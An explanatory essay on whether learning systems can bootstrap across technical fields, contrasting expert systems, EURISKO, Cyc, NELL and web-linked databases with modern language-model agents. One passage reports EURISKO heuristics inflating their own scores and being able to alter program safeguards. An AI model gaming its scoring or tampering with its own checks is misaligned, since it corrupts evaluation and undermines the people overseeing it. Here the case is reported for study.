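# Can a general learning system bootstrap itself across technical fields? How it differs from expert systems and web-linked databases

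## What does it mean for a learning system to bootstrap itself?

A learning system bootstraps itself when it uses abilities it already has to acquire new ones, with less outside help each time. People learn this way. Someone who can read can learn chemistry from a book, and knowing chemistry makes pharmacology easier to learn. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked whether a machine could do the same across many technical fields, and whether it could then use what it had learned about mathematics, software and hardware to redesign itself to learn better. Older computer programs hold a great deal of technical knowledge, sometimes more than any one person, but they don't use it to learn more.

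At the end of 1978, John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, took on the task of working out for the Digital Equipment Corporation which parts a customer's computer needed and how they fitted together. An engineer at Digital gave McDermott two configuration manuals. McDermott studied them and, as McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981), wrote about 250 if-then rules in roughly three man-months. The resulting program, R1 (later XCON), was an expert system, a program that reasons in one field using rules collected from human experts. When Digital's specialists found a fault in its output, McDermott wrote more rules, and by September 1979 R1 had about 750. Digital went on to use it in regular production. R1 never read the manuals itself, so their contents reached it only through the rules McDermott wrote.

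Suppose that someone loads the same manuals into a database of facts. A query about how many slots a part needs now brings back the number at once, and a link to the web puts millions of other facts within reach. Configuring the computer is still somebody else's job, because the methods of lookup and inference stay as programmers wrote them. (That goes even for Cyc, a vast store of common-sense knowledge with a reasoning engine attached.)

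In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Qwen3-Max on Cangjie, a programming language that Huawei released in June 2024 and in which the public had written very little code. Given only a description of the task, the model wrote a correct program for 7.7% of 155 problems. With tools for browsing and searching the official documentation and for running code, and up to 15 turns, it solved 73.6% without retraining. A version that could only query the documentation, in up to five rounds, before writing its answer solved 52.9%. Without the ability to run code, the full system fell to 53.6%, about the same as the version that could only query the documentation. Removing the search tool instead lowered the score just as much. Looking things up therefore accounts for most of the gain, and running code seems to account for the last twenty points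 or so.

### Three tests

*Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) distinguishes general learning from expert systems and knowledge databases by the ability to acquire knowledge and skills, regardless of how much knowledge a system already contains. Three tests can be used to apply this distinction.

These systems differ in where their knowledge comes from. R1's knowledge came from McDermott. A web-linked database, a store of facts that people build from the web or query over it, gets its knowledge from pages through extraction methods that people have fixed. A general learner, which can acquire skill in many fields without being redesigned for each, learns from whatever documents and experience it can get. But the source of a system's knowledge isn't enough to show that it is a general learner. A chess program that learns by playing against itself gets almost nothing from human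 experts, yet it is still a narrow system, one that is competent in only a single task or field.

Expert systems, databases and general learners respond differently to a problem that nobody foresaw. R1 matched rules to the situation, and when no rule for a subtask matched, it treated the subtask as finished, whether or not it was. A database returns nothing or its closest match. A general learner makes an attempt, looks at the result and tries something else. It may well fail. Even with access to the documentation, Qwen3-Max got about a quarter of the Cangjie problems wrong.

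The most telling test is what a system needs in order to add a field. For R1, even a closely related problem was much harder. Configuring the PDP-11, another line of Digital computers, was in the abstract essentially the same problem R1 had solved, but the PDP-11 had over ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. McDermott later thought that Digital would never have adopted R1 if the project had started there. A database can easily take in more facts of a familiar kind, but it needs a programmer to add a new kind of fact or inference. The general learner in the Cangjie experiment needed a manual, a compiler, some test cases and computing time.

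Generality also trades off against performance on specific tasks. Voss gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, which would not have won if its designers had also wanted it to learn language and direct air traffic. Generality comes in degrees, which is why researchers have tried to define it formally.

### The parts of a present-day learner

The learner in the Cangjie experiment was a *model*, a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or sound and predicts what should come next. Its *weights* are the billions of numbers inside that function, and they store whatever the model retains from training. In *pretraining*, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights after each batch to make the next prediction slightly less wrong.

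*Reinforcement learning* usually follows. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a *verifier* scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights toward the kind of output that scored well. The verifier might be a unit test (a short program that checks whether another program gives the right result), a proof checker, a laboratory experiment or a second model. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, reserve the word "verifier" for checkers that come with guarantees and call the others judges. Common usage is looser, but the two do differ in reliability. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers with much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, but doubts that such progress extends to everything a system would need to improve itself.

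A model's weights normally don't change while a person is using it, so it can learn new things only from its input. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. This is why the model in the Cangjie result started each problem with no memory of the last one and in effect learned the language again each time. The result is therefore only a beginning by the standard of needing less help with each step.

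An *agent* is a model in a loop. It takes an action, such as running code or searching a document, receives the result, and acts again until it reaches a stopping point. The *harness* is the code, tools, memory and instructions around the model that make the loop possible. Both people and the agent can read and edit the harness, so Chen and colleagues consider changes to it the most concrete case of an agent rewriting itself. *Compute* is the computing power used to train models, run them and do experiments. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. A new model may therefore learn better than the last one because it had more compute, without any bootstrapping.

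### Three senses of bootstrapping

The Cangjie experiment shows bootstrapping in the sense that the model used old knowledge to enter a new field. Qwen3-Max already had knowledge of Java, and its score on translating Java programs into Cangjie rose from 0% to 72.1%. Huawei's compiler reported the errors and people had written the test cases, so the model did not produce its own standard of success.

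AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, generated its own training signal. A neural network proposed moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure then looked ahead from each position and usually found better moves than the network had proposed alone. Training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the results of the games, and the improved network then guided a stronger search. The program reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go without learning from human games. However, it learned each game from scratch, so training on chess did not improve its play at Go. A system can evidently generate its own training signal without entering new fields.

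In the most demanding sense, a system bootstraps itself by improving its *improver*, the part that proposes, tests and selects changes to the system. AlphaZero does not seem to qualify. Its better network led to better search and so to better training examples, but the learning algorithm, search procedure and network layout stayed the same throughout, and Genewein and colleagues cite it as a case of recursion that levelled off. A stricter test is to give two successive versions of a system the same compute and see whether the later one produces a better successor than the earlier one does. A system might pass this test and still be narrow, for instance by getting steadily better at tuning one kind of training code.

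Definitions of *recursive self-improvement* vary widely in what they require. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes and use the revised version in the next round. An agent that adds a useful tip to its own instructions would qualify. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a stricter definition to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which requires the system to increase its capacity to improve as well as its performance on tasks. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, which it says has not happened yet.

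Yudkowsky's version is the most useful here because it is the one in which gains lead to further gains. It doesn't require a single program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows the loop to run through agents, people, automated evaluators and machines together, and warns that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that such a loop exists. Most of the research literature is about something more modest by this standard. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers in their survey study improvement against a fixed outside evaluator.

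### Good's argument

The case for expecting a great deal from such a loop goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, makes the argument in three sentences. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
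2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. One of those machines would be better than its own designer at designing machines, and the same would hold for its successors.
5. Each machine in the series does build the next.
6. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

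Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument depends mostly on steps 4 and 5. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the fullest philosophical reconstruction of the argument, supports the start of step 4 as follows. If people built the machine, and it is better than people at designing machines, then it can design a machine better than any that people can design, and therefore better than itself. This gives one step beyond the human level. Further steps depend on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

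Chalmers gives three ways the thesis might fail: intelligence might have a ceiling, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, fifty generations multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. If returns diminish so that the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, infinitely many generations raise intelligence by only about 21% in total. The first step is the same in both cases, so we can learn very little about which series a system is in by watching it improve itself once. Thorstad (2024) develops this objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he argues that the case for the thesis rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not adequately supported.

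Chalmers adds a condition to step 5, that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

### Why breadth matters

Good's premise 1 grants the machine every intellectual ability at once, so he didn't have to ask how broad its abilities must be. That question is open for actual systems, which are better at some tasks than others. Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence, only some capacity whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems with still more of it. He gives the example of programming, where perhaps a system that programs better can write one that programs better still, and other abilities improve alongside.

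Whether programming reinforces itself in this way depends on what else building an AI system requires. Someone has to work out the mathematics of the learning algorithm, write the software that trains a model across thousands of chips, collect or generate the data, design and manufacture the chips, and run experiments to find out which ideas work. Anthropic divides its own part of this work into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting them). It reports that speeding up one part of a process tends to make another part the bottleneck.

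Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose programming made up 60% of the work of building AI and a system did it 100 times faster. The whole would go a little under 2.5 times faster. Even infinitely fast programming would only raise that to 2.5, because the other 40% of the work would still take as long as before.

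Some of that waiting would remain even for a system that was good at all of them. Genewein and colleagues write that AI is not an "armchair science". Large training runs take time, and getting chip designs sooner doesn't speed up the factories. But Amdahl's formula treats the division of the work as fixed, which it may not be. Genewein and colleagues note that more capable systems might form better hypotheses and need fewer experiments to test them. Skill in one part of the work would then leave less of another part to do.

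## Why could expert systems not extend themselves?

An expert system has two parts. The *rule base* holds the knowledge people have given the system about its field, mostly as if-then rules, and the *inference engine* is a general procedure for applying those rules to a case. R1's engine worked forwards from the facts of an order to their consequences. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections, worked backwards. It started from a question, such as which organism was causing an infection, and looked for rules that could answer it. It then tried to establish whether the conditions of those rules were met, using further rules or the doctor's answers.

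Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so each of MYCIN's rules carried a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Here is a short chain in MYCIN's style, with invented rules and numbers:

1. If the patient has had a headache for at least a week, the meningitis came on slowly (0.8).
2. If the meningitis came on slowly and a stained sample of spinal fluid shows no bacteria, the cause is tuberculosis (0.5).
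3. If the patient has had close contact with a tuberculosis patient, the cause is tuberculosis (0.4).

Suppose the doctor is sure about the sample and the contact, but only 0.9 certain about the headache. The engine calculates a conclusion's certainty by multiplying the rule's factor by the certainty of its weakest condition. Rule 1 therefore gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for a slow onset, and rule 2 gives 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.36 for tuberculosis. Rule 3 gives 0.4 for the same conclusion. When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties *x* and *y*, the engine combines them as *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so the certainty of tuberculosis is 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.64, or about 0.62. If the doctor asks for the reasoning, the engine shows the rules it used.

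Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, describe MYCIN's reasoning as simple and partly ad hoc, and argue that the strength of expert systems lay almost entirely in what people had put into them. Their best example is DENDRAL, a Stanford program from the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules. Topology alone allows almost 43 million arrangements of atoms for the formula C20H43N. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form left 14.7 million, and rules for reading a mass spectrum, together with basic chemistry, left about 1.07 million. Adding chemists' rules of thumb for nuclear magnetic resonance data left one. With these rules, DENDRAL did not need a faster computer to search all 43 million arrangements.

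### Performance within the field

Doctors often disagree about the right treatment, which makes a program like MYCIN hard to grade. To deal with this, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) used a blind comparison in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. They took ten difficult meningitis cases and collected ten prescriptions for each, from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident, a medical student and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside specialists rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written each one or that a computer had written some of them.

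The specialists who judged the prescriptions found 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable organism, and neither did three of the Stanford specialists or the treating doctors. It received 52 acceptable ratings to the best specialist's 50, a lead far too small to show that it was better. But the result does show that a few hundred rules could match specialists on hard cases, at least when a person had already written up the patient's history and test results.

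R1, later called XCON, grew from 750 rules in 1979 to about 6,200 by 1987, and Digital's staff were changing about half of them every year as the company's products changed. Digital estimated that the system saved it tens of millions of dollars a year, enough to justify paying for this work. But after eight years of configuring computers, XCON was no better at learning how to configure them.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

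Every rule had to come from a person, and experts couldn't simply dictate what they knew. According to Lenat and Feigenbaum, between 50 and 1,000 rules were enough for competent performance at many useful tasks, and about as many again took a system most of the way to full expertise. Nobody had written those rules down, so the builders had to run an unfinished system, show its mistakes to an expert, and turn the corrections into more rules. Researchers called this difficulty the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. Some systems had tools that helped the expert find a faulty rule, but the expert still had to fix it.

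Rules also interact. Suppose someone adds a fourth rule to the tuberculosis example, under which sharing a home with a tuberculosis patient supports the diagnosis with a factor of 0.4. For a patient who caught the disease at home, the certainty rises from 0.62 to about 0.77, although the new rule mostly repeats the evidence in rule 3. Each rule is reasonable alone, but the builders have to look for more of these overlaps as rules are added. The engine can't find them because it has no representation of what the rules mean.

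Learning from examples might have avoided the interviews, but there were too few examples. Edward Feigenbaum, who had led much of the Stanford work, gives an illustration in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a transcript of a meeting of expert-systems pioneers. He recalls a program for lung disease that had about 400 rules and was built from roughly 215 cases. A program could have learned very little from the diagnoses alone in so few cases, but a doctor had explained each one. Feigenbaum compares such packaged expertise to a gold bar, and the labelled examples used in modern machine learning to grains of gold dust, of which a system needs perhaps 100,000.

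Judging by the same meeting, it took so long to get the dust because computers were thousands of times slower and there was no public internet to collect examples from.

### Brittleness

Expert systems also did badly just outside their fields. A human engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on common sense about machines, and finally on hitting it. An expert system had no such general knowledge to fall back on. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a skin disease program diagnosing measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy's complaint that such programs were hard to extend and usually did not recognise their own limits. McCarthy called them "brittle", a term that others adopted.

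Lenat and Feigenbaum report that joining narrow expert systems together had not produced a broad one. Each system's builders had simplified the world to suit one task, and the simplifications didn't fit together. For example, a program that schedules work in a factory might represent a milling machine only as free or busy. If somebody accidentally drills a hole through the machine's base plate, a person can see that the machine will still work for large parts but not for small ones that might fall through. The scheduling program has no way to represent the hole, and linking it to a second program that contains information about metal doesn't let it work out how the hole affects the schedule.

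MYCIN's builders first wrote it for blood infections and later extended it to a second field, meningitis, by adding the knowledge themselves. To build a program that could extend itself, someone had to find a way for it to write its own rules.

### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, then a graduate student at Stanford, began with a program for discovering mathematics. AM, which Lenat finished in 1976, started with 115 elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and 243 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. One heuristic recommended generalising any concept with very few examples. When AM looked for pairs of equal sets it found hardly any, so it loosened the definition and arrived at pairs of sets with the same number of members. That is a first step towards the idea of number. Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reports that AM rediscovered hundreds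 of familiar concepts in this way, along with the statement that every whole number factors into primes in only one way. (AM could propose theorems but had no means of proving them.)

AM's discoveries then became scarcer because it had moved into new areas of mathematics with heuristics written for the old ones, and it couldn't produce new heuristics. Lenat responded by treating heuristics as another subject for the program to explore. Getting this to work took about six years and resulted in EURISKO.

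EURISKO stores heuristics in the same form as concepts such as "prime number", so heuristics can operate on other heuristics. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) gives the example of a heuristic, H12, that had often succeeded. Another heuristic was to generalise anything that often succeeds, so EURISKO made a copy of H12 whose relevance test required only one of its conditions to hold instead of all of them. The copy seemed relevant much more often but was not useful any more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, each with only some chance of being followed. After a trial period, it kept the one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, and a variant of another.

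The best-known test was a naval war game, the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a futuristic fleet under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rules and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO then altered the fleet, simulated battles between the versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules for the next alterations. One design rule was that the right choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. The final fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them of one slow, heavily armoured type with many small weapons, and it won the 1981 national tournament although nobody on the project had ever played the game. After the organisers changed the rules, EURISKO kept its general lessons, designed a very different fleet and won again in 1982.

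Lenat credits the win 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and thinks neither could have won alone. The runs took 1,300 hours of computing, and about every twelve hours he went through the results, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. Most of the discoveries were loopholes. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

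In chip design, EURISKO looked for useful components for three-dimensional circuits. It started from the behaviour of charge carriers in semiconductors and quickly rediscovered known devices such as the transistor. James Gibbons, an electrical engineer at Stanford, judged this level of detail too low, and the team switched the search to paths of conduction. Heuristics favouring symmetry then led almost immediately to a small device that computed two logical functions simultaneously. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, which was frequent enough that a guided search could succeed.

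EURISKO did less well in other fields. In mathematics, it ran for 500 hours and produced 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. When it worked on its own program code, it found an occasional improvement among a great many bugs.

EURISKO clearly got better at some tasks, and some evidence suggests that it also got better at improving. In a simulation of biological evolution, random mutation produced almost no progress, while heuristics learned from earlier generations produced rapid progress. But that gain stayed within one field, and EURISKO as a whole did not bootstrap itself. Lenat had stored its main control loop in a form the program could edit, but every meaningful edit it tried introduced bugs. New fields did not need less outside help either, because a person began each one by entering its basic concepts.

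The scoring also went wrong. Lenat at first couldn't see why one early heuristic had reached almost the maximum score of 999. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics could alter any part of the program, including safeguards, so Lenat had to put a small section of code out of their reach. Modern agents that rewrite themselves have the same problem.

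### Why the gains ran out

Lenat's first explanation was the way the programs represented what they knew. AM defined each concept with a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, and made new concepts by changing the code. To generalise "set of sets", for example, it could replace "set" with "list" in the definition and get "list of lists", a sensible idea. This worked because Lisp is so close to mathematics that many useful concepts take only a line or two. As AM built on its own discoveries, the definitions grew to half a page, and blind changes to code that long rarely produce anything useful.

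Heuristics had the same problem from the start. Many were more than a page of Lisp code long, and when Lenat first let them modify one another, the results were terrible. Progress came only after years of dividing them into small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, conclude that how a program represents its concepts is crucial to what it can discover. AM's success therefore owed a good deal to Lisp's designers, and its methods could not be expected to work as well in other subjects.

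By 1987 Lenat had a different explanation. He and Feigenbaum wrote that the programs were limited by how little they knew to begin with, not by computing time or representation. They compared AM and EURISKO to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees. In their view, learning speeds up as knowledge grows, but only past a threshold no program had come near, so people would have to enter the first large body of knowledge by hand. Lenat had already started doing this with Cyc.

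The two explanations imply different remedies, and neither was properly tested. Lenat admits that the argument from the programs' record is circular, because the criteria used to explain their successes and failures came from that same record. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a methodological failure, arguing that no follow-up studies had established why it worked. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observes that the "automated super-mathematicians" AM had seemed to promise never appeared.

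### Strong systems that stayed narrow

Hand-written rules were only part of the problem. Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine, relied much less on rules than on search. It examined about 200 million positions a second, scoring them with a formula that engineers and grandmasters had tuned. Lenat and Feigenbaum had allowed for this kind of success ten years earlier. Looking *n* moves ahead with *b* choices at each move means examining about *b*^*n* positions, so extra speed adds little depth. With 35 choices, a machine a thousand times faster sees only about two moves further, counting each player's turn as a move (good pruning roughly doubles that). But beating every human at chess is a fixed target, so a large enough increase in speed can reach it. Deep Blue's speed did not help it with anything except chess.

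Unlike expert systems, DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from data. Its second version, released in 2020, uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict its folded shape, often about as accurately as a laboratory experiment. Its neural network adjusted its weights on protein structures that biologists had determined over decades, so nobody had to write folding rules. Few other fields had such a large supply of valuable data. DeepMind also used a trained version to predict about 350,000 more structures, then trained a new version partly on the most reliable ones. AlphaFold had escaped the knowledge acquisition bottleneck and learned partly from its own output, but it could still only predict protein structures. To make it handle DNA and drug molecules as well, DeepMind's researchers redesigned the network and trained it again.

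## Can a database linked to the web learn on its own?

Databases linked to the web cover a much broader range of subjects than AlphaFold. Volunteers and their software have been filling Wikidata since 2012. It covers proteins, politicians, rivers and much else, and it grows every day. DBpedia holds facts that programs extract from Wikipedia. Both follow the standards of the Semantic Web, a proposal by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, to publish facts in a form that programs can use directly.

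The basic unit is a *triple*, made of a subject, a relation and an object. Suppose a small database holds six of them:

- Schrödinger – born in – Vienna
- Pauli – born in – Vienna
- Meitner – born in – Vienna
- Schrödinger – received – Nobel Prize in Physics
- Pauli – received – Nobel Prize in Physics
- Einstein – received – Nobel Prize in Physics

To ask which winners of the physics prize came from Vienna, a user writes two patterns that share a blank:

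- ?person – born in – Vienna
- ?person – received – Nobel Prize in Physics

Schrödinger, Pauli and Meitner match the Vienna pattern, and Schrödinger, Pauli and Einstein match the prize pattern. The query engine returns Schrödinger and Pauli, who match both. Wikidata identifies Vienna by its own web address. If another database uses the same address for its facts about Vienna, a single query can combine the two. Researchers call this *linked data*.

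### What follows from stored facts

If the user asks the same database who was born in Austria, it returns nobody. Someone first has to add the triple "Vienna – located in – Austria" and a rule that anyone born in a place was also born in any larger place that contains it. The engine can then derive three new triples, one for each person born in Vienna. Applying the rule again adds nothing. A rule like this never introduces a new thing or relation, and *n* things and *r* relations allow only *r* × *n*² triples, so the process has to stop. Here, seven things and three relations allow at most 147 triples, most of them nonsensical ("Austria – born in – Einstein").

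The derived triples may be useful, but they were already implicit in what people had entered. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example that countries have borders and Andorra is a country, so Andorra has borders. It contrasts such deductions with induction. Someone who hears that a newly discovered invertebrate has eight legs and two wings will expect other members of the species to have them too. That expectation doesn't follow from the report and might be wrong, but a learner has to take such risks to get beyond what it has been told.

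Deduction is not trivial, since every proof in mathematics draws out what some set of axioms already entails. A logic richer than triples can also express far more. "Every Swede has a king" means that one person is king to all of them, while "every Swede has a mother" does not mean that they share one, and plain triples can't mark this difference. But according to Lenat and Marcus, a logic able to express anything people say in English makes inference much too slow, so most databases of this kind use a weaker one.

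Even a fast engine with a rich logic would not learn new methods merely by drawing conclusions. A database containing every fact in a chemistry textbook can return the statement that a reaction conserves atoms, but it can't balance an equation unless somebody has supplied a procedure. A student who sees a few worked examples can usually balance equations that aren't in the book.

### Cyc and the plan to learn by reading

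Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984, hoping that enough hand-entered common sense would eventually make this kind of learning possible. His team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence, writing down what the author assumed readers already knew. If an article describes a process that uses up coke to turn ore into metal, for example, readers can infer that coke and ore are both worth less than the metal. Another example was the pair of sentences "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader can infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon.

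Lenat and Feigenbaum explained the plan in 1987 by comparing two speeds. People enter knowledge at a roughly constant rate, while a program that learns by reading starts slowly and speeds up. Once reading becomes faster than hand entry, the builders can switch to it. After the program has read most of what people know, it has to make its own discoveries to keep learning. They expected the hand-entry stage to need fewer than a million *frames* (records of one concept each), about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They expected reading to take perhaps another decade and produce a system with human breadth and depth of knowledge. They were more confident that broad knowledge was necessary than they were of this timetable, for which they claimed only "suggestive" evidence.

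By 1995, Lenat and colleagues had spent about 100 person-years on Cyc and written roughly a million axioms by hand, and the program had inferred and saved millions more. The team had avoided language understanding and machine learning, which Lenat (1995) called "free-lunch" tactics. Hand entry continued for decades. By the mid-2020s, Cyc had about 30 million assertions and had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The labour was ten times what Lenat and Feigenbaum had forecast for the first stage.

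These totals allow a rough check on whether Cyc's knowledge had begun to speed up its learning. They average about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995 and 15,000 assertions per person-year over the whole project. The comparison is crude, since some assertions take far more work than others. But if Cyc had learned to read well enough to replace the people typing in assertions, the rate should have risen by much more than half.

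Cyc found paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a version that let doctors search for patients with a particular combination of procedure and infection, and showed the reasoning behind each match. In finance, Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. Its knowledge base contained the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. A database of share trades would not produce this kind of common-sense inference. But Cyc was still deducing from hand-written rules, and people had to supply new knowledge and a new interface for the hospital version.

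Cyc may have fallen short because the threshold was further off than Lenat thought, in which case its record doesn't refute his plan. Language models give a better reason to doubt the plan. In 1989 Lenat argued in *When Will Machines Learn?* that the lack of a base like Cyc was the major bottleneck for programs that acquire knowledge automatically. Language models have since acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge by training on text, without anybody first entering a large body of common sense by hand. They in effect started with Lenat's second stage. Lenat and Marcus reply that such models produce what is plausible rather than what is correct, and they want to combine them with a system like Cyc. Doing so may well improve reliability, but that wouldn't show that hand entry had to come first.

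### NELL, a database that learned to read

The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, is the hardest case to classify. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University set it running in January 2010. Each day it had to extract more facts from the web and get better at extracting them. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the first 67 days. The researchers gave NELL 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. They also gave it two billion sentences from the web.

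Part of NELL worked as follows:

1. It searched the sentences for phrases that often surround known examples. Around the names of cities, it might find "mayor of X".
2. It used these phrases to find new candidates. If "mayor of" comes before an unfamiliar name, that name may be a city.
3. It gave a candidate that *c* different phrases had picked out a confidence of 1 − 0.5^*c*. One phrase gives 0.5, two give 0.75, and four give about 0.94.
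4. It accepted any candidate with a confidence above 0.9, or a weaker one that several of its methods had proposed.
5. It added the accepted candidates to its examples and started again.

NELL also extracted names from lists and tables on web pages, and learned which word endings were typical of a category (a name ending in "peak" is probably a mountain). It searched its own database for rules and found, for example, that an athlete probably plays in the same league as their team. A person spent a few minutes checking each batch of new rules and rejected about 8% of the rules.

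Unlike Wikidata's query engine, NELL therefore used facts it had extracted to learn new ways of extracting facts, which is bootstrapping in a fairly strict sense. But its accuracy fell as it ran. NELL accepted 242,453 facts in 66 rounds, and Carlson and colleagues checked a random sample of 100 from each third of the run. They judged 90% correct in the first third, 71% in the second and 57% in the last. With samples this small, each figure could be off by several points, but not by enough to explain the fall. At those rates, NELL added about 9,000 false facts in the first third and 33,000 in the last.

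Some of the decline was to be expected, because NELL found the easy facts first. The rest came from mistakes that led to further mistakes, which researchers call *semantic drift*. For instance, NELL had correctly filed "cookies" under baked goods. But web pages also use the word for small files that a browser stores, and say that cookies "are enabled in" the browser. NELL treated "X are enabled in" as a phrase about baked goods, and so proposed "persistent cookies" as a new example. The method that looked at word endings had learned that things ending in "cookies" are baked goods, so it classified the phrase the same way. NELL accepted the error because two methods supported it. This version of NELL never removed accepted facts, so the error stayed among the examples for later rounds.

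Requiring agreement is a safeguard only if the methods make different mistakes. If two methods each accept 10% of bad candidates independently, both will accept only 1%. In the cookie case, the methods weren't independent, because both had learned from the same word. Any system that trains on its own output runs a similar risk. Drift was also much worse in some categories than in others. In samples of 25, accuracy stayed at 100% for record labels but fell from 40% to 20% to zero for card games, where casino spam filled the web pages.

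NELL's later record is better. By July 2017 it had collected 117 million candidate facts, although it held only about 3% of them with high confidence. Its builders also retrained NELL from twelve earlier states of the database and found that the versions trained from later states read more accurately. This is consistent with the falling figures from 2010, which measured the newest facts in the database rather than NELL's skill at reading.

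People contributed to that improvement by correcting tens of thousands of NELL's errors, though they did so less often as time went on. The researchers also added new learning methods and, once NELL could handle them, new kinds of task. NELL could propose new relations, but people filtered the proposals. Its method for picking out noun phrases never changed, and it kept searching for new countries long after it had found nearly all of them. So NELL got better at reading, but it did not improve the way it learned. Its breadth was also limited, because it learned only to collect facts, though it could do so as readily about drugs as about baseball.

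### Watson and Wolfram|Alpha

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It had no internet connection during the game and worked from about 200 million pages of stored text. For each clue, Watson searched the text for possible answers, and hundreds of small programs scored the evidence for each one. Watson had learned how much each score should count from thousands of old clues with known answers, but engineers had designed the procedure around questions with short, definite answers.

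Medicine has few questions like that. A doctor choosing a cancer treatment must weigh messy patient records against evidence that may conflict, and there is no archive of past clues with the right answers. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it before routine use. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York trained another version. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations and linked them to training on a few invented patients. Watson had access to more medical text than any doctor could read, but its builders again ran into the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

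Wolfram|Alpha, which opened to the public in 2009, also goes beyond stored facts by calculating answers, such as an integral that nobody has ever entered. Its staff check the data and write the algorithms, and when it lacks a method for some kind of problem, they have to write one. Answering many questions about integrals doesn't make it better at chemistry.

### What web search adds to a language model

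A language model can use the web without anyone turning it into triples. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program finds passages related to a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write an answer. Many systems convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then choose the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Agents can also write their own searches, read the results and search again. In either case, the model's weights stay the same, so it learns from the passages only while they are in its input.

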